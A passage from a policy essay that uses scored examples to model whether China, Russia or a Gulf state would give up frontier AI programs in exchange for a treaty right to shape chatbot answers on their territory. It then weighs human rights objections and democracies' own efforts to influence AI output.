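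The package gets only 7 for control because a foreign company would carry out the government's instructions. China's own models get 9 for capability because they trail by a few months. The Gulf state's contract provides the same models as the treaty but leaves more decisions to the developer.

Russia gains the most in this example, but it also has good reason to fear a cutoff. Suppose there is an even chance that the supplier ends the service. If that happened, Russia would fall back on its own models, which would have slipped further behind while its program was closed. They score 2 for capability and 9 for control, a total of 11. The package is now worth 14, the average of 17 and 11, so Russia's gain shrinks from 4 points to 1. If Russia thought the chance of a cutoff was two in three, it would gain nothing.

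The Gulf state could also be cut off, but its alternative is a contract that the developer could end too, so the risk affects its choice less.

These figures are for the whole package. To isolate the value of the right, suppose Russia could have the foreign models without it, and that ordinary foreign models score 2 for control. That offer would be worth 12, one point less than Russia's own models, so Russia would turn it down. Adding the right changes Russia's loss of 1 into a gain of 4, and China's loss of 7 into a loss of 2. The right is worth five points to each government, but only Russia would accept the package.

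China would break even if the treaty's control score rose from 7 to 9, which is almost as much control as it has over its own companies. It would also break even if the capability score of its own models fell from 9 to 7, perhaps because it could no longer get enough chips.

The example leaves out the military and economic value of a frontier program, which makes the bargain look better for China than it is. It also leaves out the benefit of having other countries stop. If Chinese leaders came to believe that advanced AI might escape human control, an American promise to stop could matter far more to them than two points. But then they would want the treaty even without a right over chatbots' answers.

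### What happens if control matters more

So far a point of control has counted as much as a point of capability. An authoritarian government might care more about control than that. If each point of control is worth *w* points of capability, the gain is the difference in capability plus *w* times the difference in control:

- China: (10 − 9) + *w*(7 − 10) = 1 − 3*w*
- A Gulf state: (10 − 10) + *w*(7 − 5) = 2*w*
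- Russia: (10 − 4) + *w*(7 − 9) = 6 − 2*w*
- Russia with an even chance of a cutoff: (6 − 4) + *w*(8 − 9) = 2 − *w*

| Weight on control (*w*) | China | Gulf state | Russia | Russia, even chance of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +1.75 |
| 1 | −2 | +2 | +4 | +1 |
| 2 | −5 | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | −8 | +6 | 0 | −1 |

China would accept only if it cared less than a third as much about control as about capability, which is hard to believe of a government that tests nearly every public chatbot. The Gulf state gains if it cares about control at all. Russia's gain disappears if it cares three times as much about control as about capability, or twice as much if it expects a 50% chance of a cutoff.

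The more China and Russia care about control, the less they will value a treaty right, because they have more control over their own models than any treaty would give them. Caring more about control makes a government want the right more only if it now depends on a foreign developer's goodwill.

But the Gulf result depends heavily on the contract. If OpenAI sold the UAE everything it asked for, the contract would also score 7 for control, and the treaty would add nothing except perhaps a firmer promise.

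### Answers at home and answers abroad

The right discussed so far covers users on a state's own territory. A government might prefer a right over what models tell foreigners about it. Saudi Arabia, for example, might want ChatGPT to describe the crown prince favorably to a pension fund manager in Toronto who is deciding whether to invest in the kingdom.

An authoritarian government probably cares more about what chatbots tell its own citizens than what they tell Canadians, because its survival depends more on its citizens. But it can already control answers at home by fining companies, blocking services and jailing people for what they post. A treaty right in Canada would give it power over chatbots there, which it now lacks. Answers abroad may also affect sanctions, arms sales and tourism, and they reach citizens at home who use a VPN.

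At present, governments can influence foreign audiences only indirectly, and they cannot decide what ChatGPT tells a user in Canada. They can fill the internet with state media or export their own models. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes Moscow's efforts to find foreign buyers. Governments also benefit from some developers' caution, as when models refused to criticize Xi Jinping for the Oversight Board's testers in Australia.

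A right to set AI answers abroad would be much harder to grant than a right to set them at home, because governments' claims would conflict. Russia can set the answers in Moscow while Ukraine sets them in Kyiv, but if someone in Berlin asked who killed the civilians in Bucha, both governments would claim the right to decide the reply, and so might Germany. The treaty would need a rule for choosing between them, and no government would accept a rule that let its enemies decide how AI described it to the world.

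Democratic governments would also have to let a foreign ruler censor what their own citizens read. Control over answers abroad might well be worth more to China than the two points it lacks in the example, but negotiators cannot realistically offer it.

### The human rights objection

Even a right limited to a state's own territory would make foreign companies help with censorship. The UAE, for example, could require OpenAI to remove the allegations about the country's role in Sudan from ChatGPT's answers in Dubai. Other governments would have agreed to this in the treaty, so they would find it hard to object.

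The right could cover surveillance as well as censorship. A model's behavior toward users might include recording their questions or reporting anyone who asks how to organize a strike. The definition of the right does not exclude this, so the treaty would have to prohibit it explicitly.

Supporters of the bargain can answer that refusing may leave users worse off. If OpenAI will not adapt ChatGPT, the UAE could block it and send everyone to a model that the state controls completely. An adapted ChatGPT might at least show OpenAI's notice that something is missing, while a state-controlled model could present the official denial as fact.

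This reply has some force in the Gulf, where people could lose their access to foreign chatbots. It has very little in China, where the government has already pushed citizens toward models it controls. A government could also take both options, using a customized ChatGPT to analyze budgets while giving the public its own chatbot, and then the concession would have protected nobody.

The reply also works only if the treaty guarantees users something better than a state model would give them. At a minimum, it could require a notice when an answer omits something, forbid invented facts and ban reporting users to the police. But each guarantee reduces the government's control and makes the right less valuable to it, so a right with enough safeguards to satisfy critics might no longer interest the governments it was meant to attract. In the example, if these protections lowered the treaty's score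 for control from 7 to 5, the Gulf state would gain nothing over its contract. Russia's gain would fall from 4 points to 2, or to zero if there were an even chance of a cutoff.

### Democracies that want a say

Democratic governments have tried to influence chatbots' answers too. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that developers should not build into a model's answers.

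Agencies were still putting the order into practice in late 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, drafted a contract clause on AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of it, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA then made some changes and issued the policy for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The language was to take effect on October 19 (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). That same month, the Pentagon issued guidance to support Trump's two principles (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

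Like Russia's AI law, the order offers business to developers whose models meet the government's standard for values. But an American company that ignores the order loses only federal contracts. It can sell the same chatbot, which can criticize the president, to everyone else. The order could still affect the public if companies found it cheaper to train one model for all their customers.

India came closer to China's system, but only for two weeks. In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister complained that the answer broke Indian law. On March 1 the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to the public. After protests from start-ups and investors, the ministry replaced it on March 15 with a version that asked companies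 to label unreliable models instead of seeking permission, but still told them not to let AI threaten the integrity of elections. In February 2026 India made labels compulsory for realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, so that people can tell they are artificial. Those rules do not require a chatbot to take any view of Modi.

France restricts what a chatbot may say about history. Denying the Holocaust is a crime there, and in November 2025 prosecutors in Paris began examining posts in which Grok repeated a denialist claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. A French negotiator could therefore hardly argue that governments should never decide which historical claims an AI may make.

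Democracies also want to shape AI answers. Some of the changes they have requested are ones nobody would call censorship, such as the Estonian curriculum in OpenAI's pilot. China, Russia and the Gulf monarchies differ in that their laws protect the government itself from criticism, and people who object have little chance of changing those laws. Protests in India ended the permission requirement within two weeks, but China kept its political bans after Chinese companies commented on the draft Interim Measures.
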